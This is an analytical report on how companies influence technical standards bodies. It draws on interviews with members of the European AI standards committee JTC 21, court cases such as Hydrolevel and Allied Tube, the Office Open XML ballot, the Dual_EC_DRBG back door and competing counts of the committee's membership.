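The research is also more than twenty years old and predates Huawei's rise in telecommunications committees. According to the University of Oxford's *Demystifying Private Sector Standards Bodies*, the research found that China and India were often underrepresented.

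### Sixteen experts on the European AI committee

The most detailed interviews about AI standards come from Mélanie Gornet's doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025). It reports 16 interviews with experts from JTC 21, carried out between April and October 2024. Gornet had joined the French national body and attended meetings of the working group that drafts the committee's main standard for the AI Act. She conducted most of the interviews with Hélène Herman, and the two had already published an account of them in a working paper, *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024).

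Three of the interviewees worked for very large technology companies, one for another multinational and two for small firms. Three came from consultancies, three from universities and three from research institutes, and one represented consumers. All were anonymous, which probably made them franker.

Under the working-group rules, experts serve in a personal capacity, but one interviewee from a large technology company said, "When you are doing standardisation, you are doing lobbying". The same person described a "dual allegiance", to the country the expert represents and to whoever pays the expert's salary, and found decisions difficult when the company's instructions contradicted personal convictions. That admission is more informative than most of the evidence on the subject, because the interviewee was speaking against their own interest and treated instructions as a normal part of the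 job. In the IEEE inquiry, by contrast, all the Huawei affiliates said they had acted independently.

Other interviewees valued their neutrality. The owner of a small firm claimed to speak as an expert and not as a company representative, but also hoped that as many countries as possible would adopt the firm's view of the technology, because that would help its business. Both statements could be true, since someone who has built a product around an idea of good design will want the standard to reflect that idea for both professional and commercial reasons. A rule that participants act in a personal capacity cannot separate these motives.

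Interviewees said that many large companies have a head of standardisation who organises their experts and sets objectives and voting strategies. An employee of one large technology company said that engineers there had been asked to concentrate on the standards supporting the AI Act. Another described gathering relevant know-how within the company and basing positions on it. Colleagues who work this way would agree partly because they share information, even if nobody told them how to vote.

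### Seven objections from one company

An academic told Gornet about presenting a proposal to the committee. Within ten seconds, seven people from different countries raised their hands to object. All seven worked for the same company, under the same team leader. Two other interviewees said they had seen similar behaviour.

Consensus in JTC 21 requires that there be no sustained opposition, so the number of countries objecting can matter. Seven objections from seven countries look like broad resistance, but a chair who knew that the objectors shared a manager might treat them as one. In plenary sessions, participants only have to display their name and country, and the code of conduct discourages anyone from pointing out such connections. Convenors, who chair the working groups, have increasingly asked experts to state their employer as well, and most groups now do this.

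The academic's story leaves out the company's reasons, which may have been good. But if all seven had the same technical objection, one of them could have explained it. The other six only made it look more widely supported, like the hundred newcomers in Resnick's example.

Gornet concludes that organising experts by country gives multinational companies disproportionate power, because they can afford to have staff in several national bodies. The small-firm owner compared the system to a row of pyramids, each with its own national industry, and said nobody had expected companies to be present in all of them. This weakens the link that Büthe and Mattli drew between a country's single voice and its domestic interests, since the same company may have helped write several countries' positions.

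The changes interviewees proposed resemble company voting. The small-firm owner would remove multinationals from the national bodies and treat each one as a country with a single voice. An expert from a research institute suggested separate delegations for large foreign companies, small businesses and academics. Either change would limit a company to one delegation, but, as the owner conceded, the national bodies would lose the experience large companies bring. Only one interviewee, from a large technology company, wanted no changes.

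### Do experts divide along company lines?

Interviewees from universities, consumer groups and small firms often accused large companies of stalling work and keeping standards vague. One said an expert could easily object to a paragraph for three hours, until the others gave up and left. Another said companies avoided numerical measures by claiming the field was not mature enough.

That claim may be a tactic, but some people with no reason to stall also believe it. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, interviewed 50 experts, including standards users and people who work for competing institutions. The interviewees also named the technology's speed and complexity, and questions that depend on values, as problems. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that established standards bodies stick to well-understood issues and leave the newest technical questions to partner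 organisations that can move faster.

Affiliation did not reliably predict what Gornet's interviewees wanted in a standard. Some experts from industry and some from civil society favoured standards that require companies to make and document their own decisions, without setting one threshold for everyone. The companies wanted to keep their freedom, while the civil society experts doubted that a standard should settle questions of fundamental rights and preferred to demand transparency. The strongest calls for technical detail came mainly from academic computer scientists, so an expert's profession may matter as much as her employer on this question.

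Alliances also shift. Gornet says Chinese companies may join academics to block proposals from American ones, and she rejects the idea of a simple contest between large companies and everyone else. This is compatible with one company's staff voting as a bloc, because the bloc still needs allies, and different ones for different clauses.

### Consultants and their clients

Four of the 16 interviewees said that companies hire consultants to represent them. The rules clearly let a consultant name the consulting firm and leave out the client when a working group asks for affiliations. A participant from a large technology company complained that "you don't know who he works for", and said that Chinese companies used this method more than American ones and paid far more. That person may have been describing competitors and gave Gornet no documents, so the comparison may be unreliable.

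IEEE's definition of affiliation would cover a consultant's client, but JTC 21's practice of displaying an employer does not. A complaint about JTC 21 that reached the European Ombudsman called for the Commission to adopt rules similar to those for its own expert groups, including public declarations by consultants.

Consultants may also have interests of their own. Several interviewees described selling advice on standards to companies outside the committee. The small-firm owner recalled telling large companies, "We are writing the standards that will regulate you", and then offering to help them comply. Someone with that business gains from a standard that companies need help to understand, even if no client has asked for a particular clause.

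### The cost of taking part

The small-firm owner spent about 300 hours a year, or roughly a day a week, on one working group. An academic who followed both JTC 21 and SC 42 spent up to 11 hours a week in meetings, some of them late at night because SC 42's secretariat is in the United States. When two meetings clashed, some experts joined both on separate computers.

Company staff can often do standards work during working hours and share it with colleagues. Academics usually have to fit it around teaching and research, and it does little for their careers because published standards do not name their authors. Some said they were putting those careers at risk. StandICT, a European programme, offers grants, but interviewees disagreed about how much the grants help, and experienced applicants are often turned down.

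The shortage of money also affects independence. Many experts have several affiliations because they need the income, and an academic may also work for a consulting firm or a private organisation. A committee member who appears independent may therefore have a commercial client. Paying academics properly for their time would remove one reason for taking such work, though some might still be tempted.

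Cost also increases the influence of anyone who can pay. One academic estimated that only about fifteen people did active work in all of JTC 21's groups combined, while the others mostly monitored them. If that is roughly right, a company could supply a fifth of the active participants by paying for three full-time experts, without breaking any rule.

### How far the accounts can be trusted

Participants more readily see company loyalty in others than in themselves. Most of the partisan votes that Jakobs's respondents described were cast by other people, and several of Gornet's interviewees accused large companies of lobbying. Admissions of their own loyalty are rarer and deserve more weight. Gornet also heard different versions of the same events, and suspected that interviewees of every kind were using her to promote their positions.

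The samples miss most people who gave up. Jakobs's respondents had stayed long enough to become important, and by one account those who opposed their employers tended to disappear. One of Gornet's interviewees knew of experts who had left because they were tired of fighting large companies. Interviews with those who remain may therefore understate the pressure on dissenters. But some people may have left out of boredom, or may blame companies for rejecting weak proposals. Interviews with former members would help tell these cases apart.

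Gornet's sample also leans towards France, since ten of the 16 interviewees belonged to the French national body. She chose interviewees to cover different kinds of participant, so four of the 16 mentioning consultants does not mean that a quarter of the committee has seen the practice.

Roberts and Ziosi also noticed loyalty to the standards body itself. One of their interviewees said that to some people who make standards, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". Long-serving participants have learned a complicated system and built careers in it. Their defence of its procedures may be sincere and well informed, but they would also lose something if it changed.

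The accounts can be compared with the records of other standards bodies:

| What participants say | What the records show | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues usually support their employer's proposal | Huawei's staff never opposed one another on the motions that IEEE recounted | Well, but the motions came from a complaint |
| Being present and respected can matter as much as technical merit | At the IETF, seeing a well-known author's name helped a draft | Well, though a name also reveals past work |
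| Companies stall drafts that threaten them | IETF standards took longer as company participation grew | Fairly well, but the data do not show who objected |
| A few companies cannot control the Wi-Fi group | In 802.11ax, motions from a private alliance's members failed far less often than others | Poorly, though the alliance had more than a few members |

The last row may reflect a change over time, since one of Jakobs's respondents wrote that "No four organizations can make 802.11 do anything" several years before the dispute over 802.11ax. It may also reflect who answered, since the leading members came mostly from large manufacturers, and an engineer whose company belongs to the winning alliance is less likely to notice that others are shut out.

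Nobody can make the same comparison for JTC 21, because its records do not link votes to companies. Minutes that listed every speaker's employer would be enough to check the story of the seven objections. One interviewee told Gornet that members considered recording the plenary sessions, but that the committee rejected the idea by consensus.

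## Court cases and disputed ballots

Courts can obtain evidence that committees don't keep. Parties to a US lawsuit must hand over letters and internal memos, and witnesses testify under oath, so a judgment can record who asked whom to do what. Two disputes about American safety codes reached the US Supreme Court in the 1980s. Later disputes over a document format and a random number generator became public through the press, formal appeals and leaked documents.

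### A letter about boilers

A heating boiler that runs low on water can overheat or explode. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which 46 US states had adopted, therefore requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. One company, McDonnell & Miller, had more than 70% of the market for these devices.

In *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court described what happened when a rival, Hydrolevel, won an important customer in early 1971. Hydrolevel's device waited briefly before cutting off a boiler's fuel, because surging water can make the level seem too low for a moment.

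John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. The chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for an insurer in which the conglomerate ITT had a controlling interest, and ITT bought McDonnell & Miller within the year. James and Hardin met over dinner in Chicago with James's colleague Eugene Mitchell, according to Texas A&M University's teaching case *American Society Of Mechanical Engineering (ASME) Versus Hydrolevel Corp*. James and Hardin then drafted a letter asking ASME whether the code allowed a time delay, worded to get a no, and Mitchell signed it.

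ASME's staff forwarded such questions to the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, so he answered a letter he had helped to write. By treating his reply as "unofficial", he avoided showing it to the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on the society's stationery. The reply said that the cut-off must work immediately and that a delay might let the water fall to a dangerous level. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff then told customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code.

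The reply was wrong because, as the appeal court pointed out, a delay is safe if the device sits high enough to stop the fuel before the water reaches the limit. After Hydrolevel complained, ASME's committee wrote in June 1972 that the code did not prohibit time delays, but it added a warning paragraph that James had suggested. Customers remained wary, and Hydrolevel eventually sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

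The code's text never changed, and nobody showed that any boiler became less safe. The proven harm was to a competitor and to customers who lost a choice of product. The case is still unusually good evidence about motive because the employer's reasoning was in writing, whereas Jakobs's respondents could only describe how careers might depend on loyalty in a committee. In November 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James because he was good at persuading code-writing committees to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products", and called this a planned strategy.

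ASME argued that it had gained nothing and that the volunteers had acted for their own ends. The Court held it liable anyway, by six votes to three, because Hardin's letter carried weight through ASME's reputation and only ASME could supervise the people using its name. The dissenting judges objected that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer had exposed it to potentially crippling damages. The majority thought that most of ASME's officials "undoubtedly" served without concern for their employers' interests, but it had no data on this. After a second trial on damages, the parties settled for 4.75 million dollars.

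ASME then began requiring at least five people, instead of two, to review each interpretation, and volunteers had to sign a statement on conflicts of interest. It also began publishing its interpretations, which was probably the most useful change, because Hydrolevel had learned of the damaging letter only months later, from a former customer. When ASME had investigated in 1974, it had commended James for being forthright without discovering that he had helped draft the question. His role came out when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975.

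### Outvoting an expert panel

The second case involved the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), whose electrical code many state and local governments adopt as law. In 1978, when almost all conduit (the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls) was steel, a manufacturer proposed that the code permit plastic conduit. The expert panel approved the proposal in December 1979, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. The proposal then needed only a simple majority at NFPA's annual meeting in May 1980.

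According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied, the largest U.S. producer of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people to join NFPA and vote against the proposal. Allied alone recruited 155, including staff from divisions that did not sell electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel interests spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits where to sit and how to vote. Few recruits had the documents they needed to follow the discussion, and none spoke.

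The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted against it, the other members favoured plastic conduit by 390 to 164, or about 70%. NFPA's board rejected an appeal, finding that the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

Allied defended itself on safety grounds, and there was a scientific basis for concern that plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in high-rise fires. The jury found that Allied had acted at least partly from a genuine belief that the product was unsafe, and that it had broken no NFPA rule. But it concluded that Allied had "subverted" the consensus process and restrained trade, and it awarded $3.8 million in damages, which the law would triple.

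Allied also claimed the immunity from competition law that companies have when they lobby legislators, because governments turn the code into law. The Court rejected this claim by seven votes to two. A company may present accurate scientific evidence to a standards body, but it has no such immunity when it fills the body with voters who share its financial interest. Following the body's rules was not enough if those rules failed to prevent bias.

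NFPA's membership rules made the case less clear-cut than it would have been under individual voting. In oral argument before the U.S. Supreme Court, counsel quoted NFPA's statement that interested members were free to designate representatives and instruct them how to vote. IEEE's bylaws forbid voters to follow such instructions, but NFPA permitted them, so the abuse was buying 230 memberships to multiply the instructed votes.

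The harm to the code is harder to establish than the harm to the process. NFPA permitted plastic conduit in buildings of less than three storeys in its 1984 code and in all buildings in 1987. The low-rise limit suggests that some people the steel companies had not recruited took the risk of fire seriously. The later approvals do not prove that the product was ready in 1980, but the panel had already judged that it was, and the recruits gave no reasons for disagreeing. If the panel was right, the vote delayed approval of a sound product by three years for low buildings and six for taller ones.

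NFPA now lets people vote at its annual technical meeting only if they have been members for at least 180 days (Hoey, 2021, *Register by to become an NFPA Member and vote*). The rule still applied in June 2026, when voters had to have joined by the previous December (National Fire Sprinkler Association [NFSA], 2026, *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide*). A transcript from NFPA (2024) indicates that members' votes go to a standards council as recommendations. It is unclear whether the lawsuit prompted either rule. The waiting period would have shut out recruits who signed up just before the meeting, but a company could still recruit voters six months ahead. NFSA openly urges eligible members to take part, and more than 90 of its members and staff sit on NFPA committees.

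### Office Open XML

Both American bodies counted votes from individuals. The dispute over Office Open XML, the file format of Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint, shows how companies can influence a system in which only countries vote. A rival format, the Open Document Format, was an ISO standard by 2006, and ISO approval of Office Open XML was likely to help Microsoft win public-sector contracts.

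Microsoft took its Office Open XML format to Ecma International, an industry association, which published it as a standard in December 2006 and submitted it to JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information technology. SC 42, the AI subcommittee, is part of JTC 1. JTC 1's fast-track procedure sent a finished industry standard to a five-month national ballot, skipping the stage at which experts from national bodies draft the text together.

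A working group of the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) decided Sweden's position. The group had discussed the OOXML format for six months, and most of its members were expected to reject it. *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007) reports that the group then grew from 9 voting members to 34 in two weeks. On 27 August 2007 it voted 25 to 6 in favour, with three abstentions, according to *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (The Register, 2007).

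The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reported that membership cost a small company 2,000 kronor and a seat in the working group cost 15,000 kronor. At those prices, 25 small companies could have joined the working group for only about 60,000 dollars in total. The article also described an e-mail telling Microsoft's business partners that they were expected to join, attend the meeting and vote yes, and that they would receive "market assistance" in return.

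Microsoft replied in *Open XML* that one employee had sent the e-mail to two partners against company policy and withdrawn it within hours, and that the e-mail had not affected the vote. BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007) reported that another Microsoft manager said money had also been promised and the offer withdrawn. Microsoft added that the rules allowed late joining and that the other side had done the same. IBM had telephoned many of the same partners to ask them to vote no, and Google had also joined late. SIS's spokeswoman agreed that both sides had joined very late.

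McNevin's account is probably oversimplified. It describes all 23 newcomers as Microsoft partners who voted yes, while the original members voted no or abstained. But Microsoft's own staff had been taking part for months, and Google was hardly a Microsoft partner in this dispute. Still, the late recruits clearly decided the vote. Many of them sold services based on Microsoft's software, so they had their own commercial reasons to support the format and may not have needed instructions.

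SIS annulled the result because it had evidence that one participant had cast more than one vote (The Register, 2007). It had no time to repeat the ballot, so Sweden abstained. The recruiting broke no SIS rule, and without the double vote Sweden's yes vote would presumably have stood.

The international ballot closed on 2 September 2007 and failed both tests. Countries could reconsider after a meeting to resolve comments, and the format passed on the second count:

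| Test | Required | September 2007 | March 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 1's participating countries in favour | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| Negative votes, all countries | At most 25% | 26% | 14% |

The best-documented abuse, in Sweden, did not affect the international result. JTC 1 had 41 participating countries, and the first ballot fell short by more than 13 percentage points, a gap that one more yes vote could not have closed.

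ISO (2008) attributed the change to the revisions. Countries had sent in 3,500 comments, covering just over 1,000 separate issues after duplicates were removed, and delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with them. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, and the heads of ISO and IEC responded in a memo transcribed in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008).

South Africa complained that the delegates had discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 proposed responses and had approved most of the others in blanket votes. The chiefs replied that the meeting had discussed every issue a country named as a priority, and that delegates had accepted the voting method by 29 votes to none, with two abstentions. Some countries objected that they had not received the final text before they confirmed or changed their votes. The memo calls this objection "Correct but irrelevant", because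 the rules required only the original draft and the list of changes.

South Africa also objected that large multinationals could influence many national bodies, and that this resulted in "block-voting". The chiefs answered that the procedure had followed the rules and that national bodies should judge anything else through their votes. This does not answer the objection, because if companies had influenced those bodies, the votes could not show that the influence was harmless. However, South Africa's complaint does not prove that companies determined the votes, and many countries may have changed theirs because the revised format was better.

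The OOXML appeals failed because none won the support of two-thirds of the members of ISO's and IEC's management boards, according to a press release reproduced in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). Six national bodies then questioned ISO's relevance, the Mail & Guardian reported in *SA joins ISO dissent over Microsoft decision* (2008).

The clearest threat to technical quality was haste. Experts cannot properly check a thousand changes in five days, and the countries that voted in March had only editing instructions to work from. Even so, the initial rejection improved the draft by forcing Ecma to answer the comments. Jaeschke (2015), in *Change in process regarding producing a consolidated reprint*, noted that the 2011 and 2012 editions both contained corrections. Large standards often need corrections, so this is weak evidence that the 2008 text was unusually poor.

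Jaeschke also mentions in the message that JTC 1 had aligned its separate rules with the general ISO/IEC Directives by 2015. The dispute may have contributed to this, but the change applied to all of JTC 1's work. It did not fix the weakness seen in the Swedish case, because each national body sets its own rules on who may join and how soon new members may vote.

### A generator that its designer could predict

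The employer in the fourth case was a government agency. Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker cannot guess, and software usually produces them by stretching a short random seed into a long stream. In 2006 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, approved four methods for this. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's communications and intercepts other people's. NSA staff helped develop the NIST text, and the method also went into an ISO/IEC standard.

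The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure in which it is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work backwards to the number. At each step the generator multiplies Q by a secret number s and publishes most of the result. It multiplies P by the same s to get its next secret. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ. Then

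$$e\,(sQ)=s\,(eQ)=sP$$

Anyone who knows e can therefore use a published output to work out the generator's next secret and predict everything that follows. The published output leaves out 16 bits, but a computer can quickly try all 65,536 possibilities. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft engineers, presented this attack in August 2007. They did not accuse NIST or NSA of planning it, because outsiders could not tell whether the designers knew e.

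The committee had been warned. In 2006, cryptographers reported that the output was slightly biased, and the method was far slower than the alternatives. In 2004, John Kelsey of NIST asked where Q came from. A contractor who worked on the draft replied by e-mail that NSA had rejected the idea of generating Q in a way others could check, and that he had been told not to discuss it publicly. NIST released the e-mail years later.

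Defenders could argue that users were free to choose one of the other three methods, and that the standard let them generate their own points. However, products that needed US government certification had to use the published points. NIST said that it would never deliberately weaken a standard, and that the law required it to consult NSA. In 2015 a senior NSA official said it was regrettable that the agency had failed to drop its support after 2007, but he did not admit to a back door.

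In this case the harm to technical quality is much clearer than any procedural abuse. A random number generator is unfit for use if its designer may be able to predict its output, whatever the designer intended. The evidence on intent is strong but incomplete. *The New York Times* reported in September 2013 that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that NSA had engineered the weakness, but nobody has published e. The danger was also practical. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers then worked out that an intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another.

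The experts deferred to colleagues who knew more and whose employer had a different purpose. Nobody packed a meeting or miscounted a vote. A rule requiring anyone who supplies a constant to show how they chose it might have helped, but a ban on corporate influence would not have. NIST advised against using the method in 2013 and removed it in the 2015 revision. Outside reviewers told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge NSA's advice independently. In 2016, NIST published a statement of how it develops cryptographic standards.

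### Why these cases are unusual

Cases like these involve a tiny share of standards. The brief by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission counted 32,000 standards from more than 420 private organisations in the United States in the mid-1980s. Dividing two famous lawsuits by that number would give a misleading rate of abuse, because most standards have little commercial importance and some abuses never come to light.

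Disputes reach the courts when a company has lost sales and can afford to sue. Hydrolevel sued in 1975 and won in the Supreme Court in 1982, after it had gone out of business. Press coverage depends on someone having a reason to complain, and Office Open XML had influential opponents, including IBM, Google and free-software campaigners. IEEE handled the dispute over 802.20 internally, and many smaller disputes probably never leave the committee.

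Crude methods of influencing a ballot are also easier to prove, because walkie-talkies, a rush of new members or an e-mail offering rewards leave witnesses or documents. When an engineer argues for a vaguer clause on her employer's behalf, the only evidence is her technical argument, which may be a good one.

Competition law also biases which disputes reach court, because it protects rivals whom a standard unfairly excludes. Both Supreme Court cases were about established manufacturers invoking safety to keep out a new product. When every manufacturer on a committee prefers a weak safety requirement, no competitor loses anything, and the people at risk may not know that the standard exists. Such capture would rarely lead to a competition case, even if it were common.

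## Who sits on the European and international AI committees

Whether manufacturers could quietly settle on a weak safety requirement for AI depends partly on how many of the people drafting it work for them. There are two published counts for JTC 21, which writes the standards for the AI Act. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint later reached the European Ombudsman, reported that companies and consultancies supplied 55% of the members it could identify. In February 2026 the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Both statements could be true, because the counts covered different people and may have classed consultants differently.

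### Why ETSI did not get the job

The EU recognises three European standards organisations, but the European Commission asked only CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* says that the EU reportedly left out ETSI because US and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there. This fits the Commission's complaint in 2022 about uneven voting power at ETSI. The choice may also have been practical, since CEN and CENELEC had already set up a committee for the work, JTC 21, in June 2021, nearly two years before the request. ETSI still has a small part in the work, since JTC 21's cybersecurity group works with ETSI's experts on securing AI.

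If the choice was meant to limit foreign companies, it changed how they take part more than whether they can. A company that would vote under its own name at ETSI can still join the national bodies of the countries where it has a branch. It no longer has its own vote there, and outsiders can't see what it wanted.

### Two counts of one committee

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", then added people whom other users' posts clearly described as involved and a few found through conference pages and similar sources. Of the 143 people on the resulting list, 54 were from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The remaining 29 were in other categories, presumably including public authorities.

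The other count comes from a March 2025 survey of JTC 21 members and experts by the committee's task group on inclusiveness, which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC, 2025) chairs. The task group asked for their nationality, gender and the interests they represented. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that 146 of the 195 eligible people responded, and warns that the sample's representativeness "cannot be fully guaranteed".

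| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published January 2025 | March 2025 |
| People covered | 143, found mainly through LinkedIn | 146 who replied, out of 195 |
| Who chose each person's category | The researchers | The respondents |
| Companies and consultancies | 78 (55%) | Less than half, by implication |
| Everyone else | 65 (45%) | More than half |

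The Commission has taken both positions on whether industry holds a majority. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), it acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants" but said it had no official figures. Thirteen months later it cited the questionnaire for the opposite conclusion, still saying it had no official figures. The membership may have changed slightly between the two statements, but the first was probably an impression and the second relied on a particular set of categories.

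### How both counts can be right

The treatment of consultants could explain the whole difference. Corporate Europe Observatory counted the 24 consultants in its sample with the 54 company employees, who alone made up 38% of the sample. But a consultant filling in the questionnaire might reasonably have ticked "independent". If seven of the 24 had done so, the share of people from outside industry would have risen from 45% to just over half.

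Consultants cannot all be classed as independent, or all as corporate. One may advise hospitals on buying software and attend at her own expense, while a chipmaker pays for another to attend. Some of the JTC 21 experts whom Gornet interviewed said that companies hire consultants to represent them, so a group labelled "independent" may include people whose clients have a large stake in the text. Corporate Europe Observatory could not find out who was paying the consultants on its list, some of whom came from Deloitte and Ernst & Young, which have many clients.

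Both counts also missed enough people to reverse either result. Suppose 74 of the 146 people who answered the questionnaire, the smallest possible majority, came from outside industry. If all 49 who did not answer worked for companies or consultancies, the share from outside industry would fall to 38% of the committee. If none of them did, it would be 63%. The same calculation for Corporate Europe Observatory's list, assuming that everyone on it was among the 195, gives a range of 40% to 67% for companies and consultancies. The true shares are probably nearer the middle of these ranges, where a small error could change which side has the majority.

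A search of LinkedIn probably finds too many consultants and too few officials, because a consultant can win clients by mentioning JTC 21 on her profile, while a civil servant gains little from it. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises their membership online, which seems too optimistic. The questionnaire may have the opposite bias, because people who care about the committee's diversity have more reason to answer questions about it. It was also open to observers, who have no vote and include Commission officials, seven of whom were observers in early 2026.

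### Heads and hours

Membership counts include both people who read the minutes twice a year and people who draft clauses every week. An officer of a national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards, although such committees may have more than a hundred members on paper. One of Gornet's interviewees described JTC 21 similarly.

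On a committee of 100 people, with 45 from companies and consultancies and 55 from elsewhere, the 45 would supply more than half of the hours if each put in only a quarter more time than the others. Company staff who do standards work as part of their job could easily exceed that. But Corporate Europe Observatory also reports that the few civil society members and independent experts are very active in working-group debates, so the gap in hours may be smaller than the gap in budgets suggests.

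The questionnaire asked how much time people spent, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), but the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman gave only shares by headcount. A breakdown of hours by interest represented would better show who shapes the text. The workload is heavy. The draft on risk management alone drew more than 1,300 comments in 2025, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) mentions that JTC 21 advised experts on managing the resulting stress.

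### The largest companies

Corporate Europe Observatory blamed a few large technology companies, but its own figures only partly support this. It found four current employees each of Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two of Amazon and at least one of Google. These 15 people made up about a tenth of the sample, roughly as many as the 13 from civil society. More than half of the company representatives came from European companies, most of which seemed to have only one representative each. JTC 21's experts have no votes, and even if they did, four people out of 143 would be too few to win one.

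The large companies have staff in several national delegations at once. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, described a company's expert defending a comment made by a colleague in another country's delegation. An anonymous expert also told the group about seven such colleagues, but this closely resembles the story Gornet heard from an academic, and both may have come from the same person. Dornier's account, given under her own name, is therefore the more useful addition.

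The national committees that decide how countries vote also have many company members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) put the share of experts representing corporate interests at 56% in the French AI committee, 50% in the British one and 58% in the Dutch one. Civil society accounted for 4% of the French members and two of the 89 British ones. The Dutch committee included more branches of Philips, the electronics company, than civil society organisations. These figures are more reliable than the count for JTC 21, because some national bodies publish their member lists and the researchers did not have to rely on LinkedIn.

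National committees also matter more, because national bodies vote on the finished standard. But the three countries may not be typical. A small country's committee could have so few members that one company's employee has far more influence than in Paris or London, or it could have mostly public officials.

Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations to JTC 21, according to the same count. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position that the national body agreed on by consensus, so this does not give Microsoft three votes. But its employees are present when the national body forms its position, and they decide how to present it. One expert pointed out that a delegate can abstain in a way that prompts others to object, or support a proposal without enthusiasm.

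Companies have also helped pay for the committee's meetings. Microsoft co-hosted the plenary of February 2024 in its Dublin office, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. The Commission replied that the host country's national body chooses the venue, and that the plenary after Dublin took place at a university in Bath. Hosting or sponsoring a meeting is weak evidence of influence over a standard's text, but the committee was careless to accept this support when people already doubted its independence.

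### Why outsiders cannot settle the question

The membership list doesn't show which count is right because it gives only each expert's national body. Even Commission officials with access to the platform can't see the experts' employers there. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the committee's secretariat for a list of participants and got no reply. When it asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, the Commission answered in August 2025 that it held no such documents.

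The Commission also suggested that anyone interested could register with a national body and join the work. A researcher who did so would have access to the minutes, but the code of conduct would limit what she could disclose.

The Commission gave personal data protection and copyright as reasons for keeping the lists and minutes private. Privacy is a serious concern for individual members, some of whom may fear pressure from employers or governments, but it is a weaker reason to withhold totals, which identify nobody. Copyright seems an odd reason to withhold a list of employers. IEEE's Wi-Fi group and some national bodies already publish such lists, so disclosure is evidently possible.

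As a modest change, CEN-CENELEC could replace both counts by requiring experts to state their employer, and any client paying for their work, when they register on the platform, and then publishing the totals for each working group. Most working groups already ask experts for their employer, but plenary attendees are not asked. This limits what the task group can learn from its planned comparison of the questionnaire with plenary attendance records.

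### Seats that public money supports

EU law requires standards organisations to include four interests in their work, and the EU funds one organisation to represent each. Together, these four organisations receive about 4.2 million euros a year on average, which has to cover all their work on standards, from toys to machinery.

| Organisation | Interest | Average EU funding a year | Role in JTC 21 |
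|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| ECOS | Environment | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group |

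Other groups take part without this status, including the children's rights organisation 5Rights, the equality network Equinet and Algorithm Audit. The Commission says that far more civil society experts take part than in standards work for other product safety laws. That is plausible, since the AI Act covers fundamental rights and earlier laws of this kind mostly dealt with physical safety. However, few civil society experts worked on those earlier standards.

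SBS has the most powerful position of the four. Its convenor runs the group that drafts three of the main standards for the AI Act and judges when the group has reached consensus. But SBS represents small businesses, whose interests can differ from those of the people the Act protects. Some small firms sell AI systems and would welcome a standard that costs little to follow, while others buy these systems and would benefit from stricter demands on the sellers. SBS and ETUC may differ about the content of standards, but they evidently agreed that JTC 21 had a problem with participation, since they jointly proposed the inclusiveness task group that it created in January 2023.

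None of the four can vote on a draft, but they have a formal right to give an opinion. In slides that CEN and CENELEC (2026) prepared for an event for their committee officers, ETUC called this right "nice to have", with "limited teeth". ETUC also pointed out that the national bodies cast the votes, and that it does not have 34 experts, one for each member of CEN and CENELEC. It said only "professional" standardisers can afford to take part. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that gathering her side's feedback while attending meetings was a full-time job.

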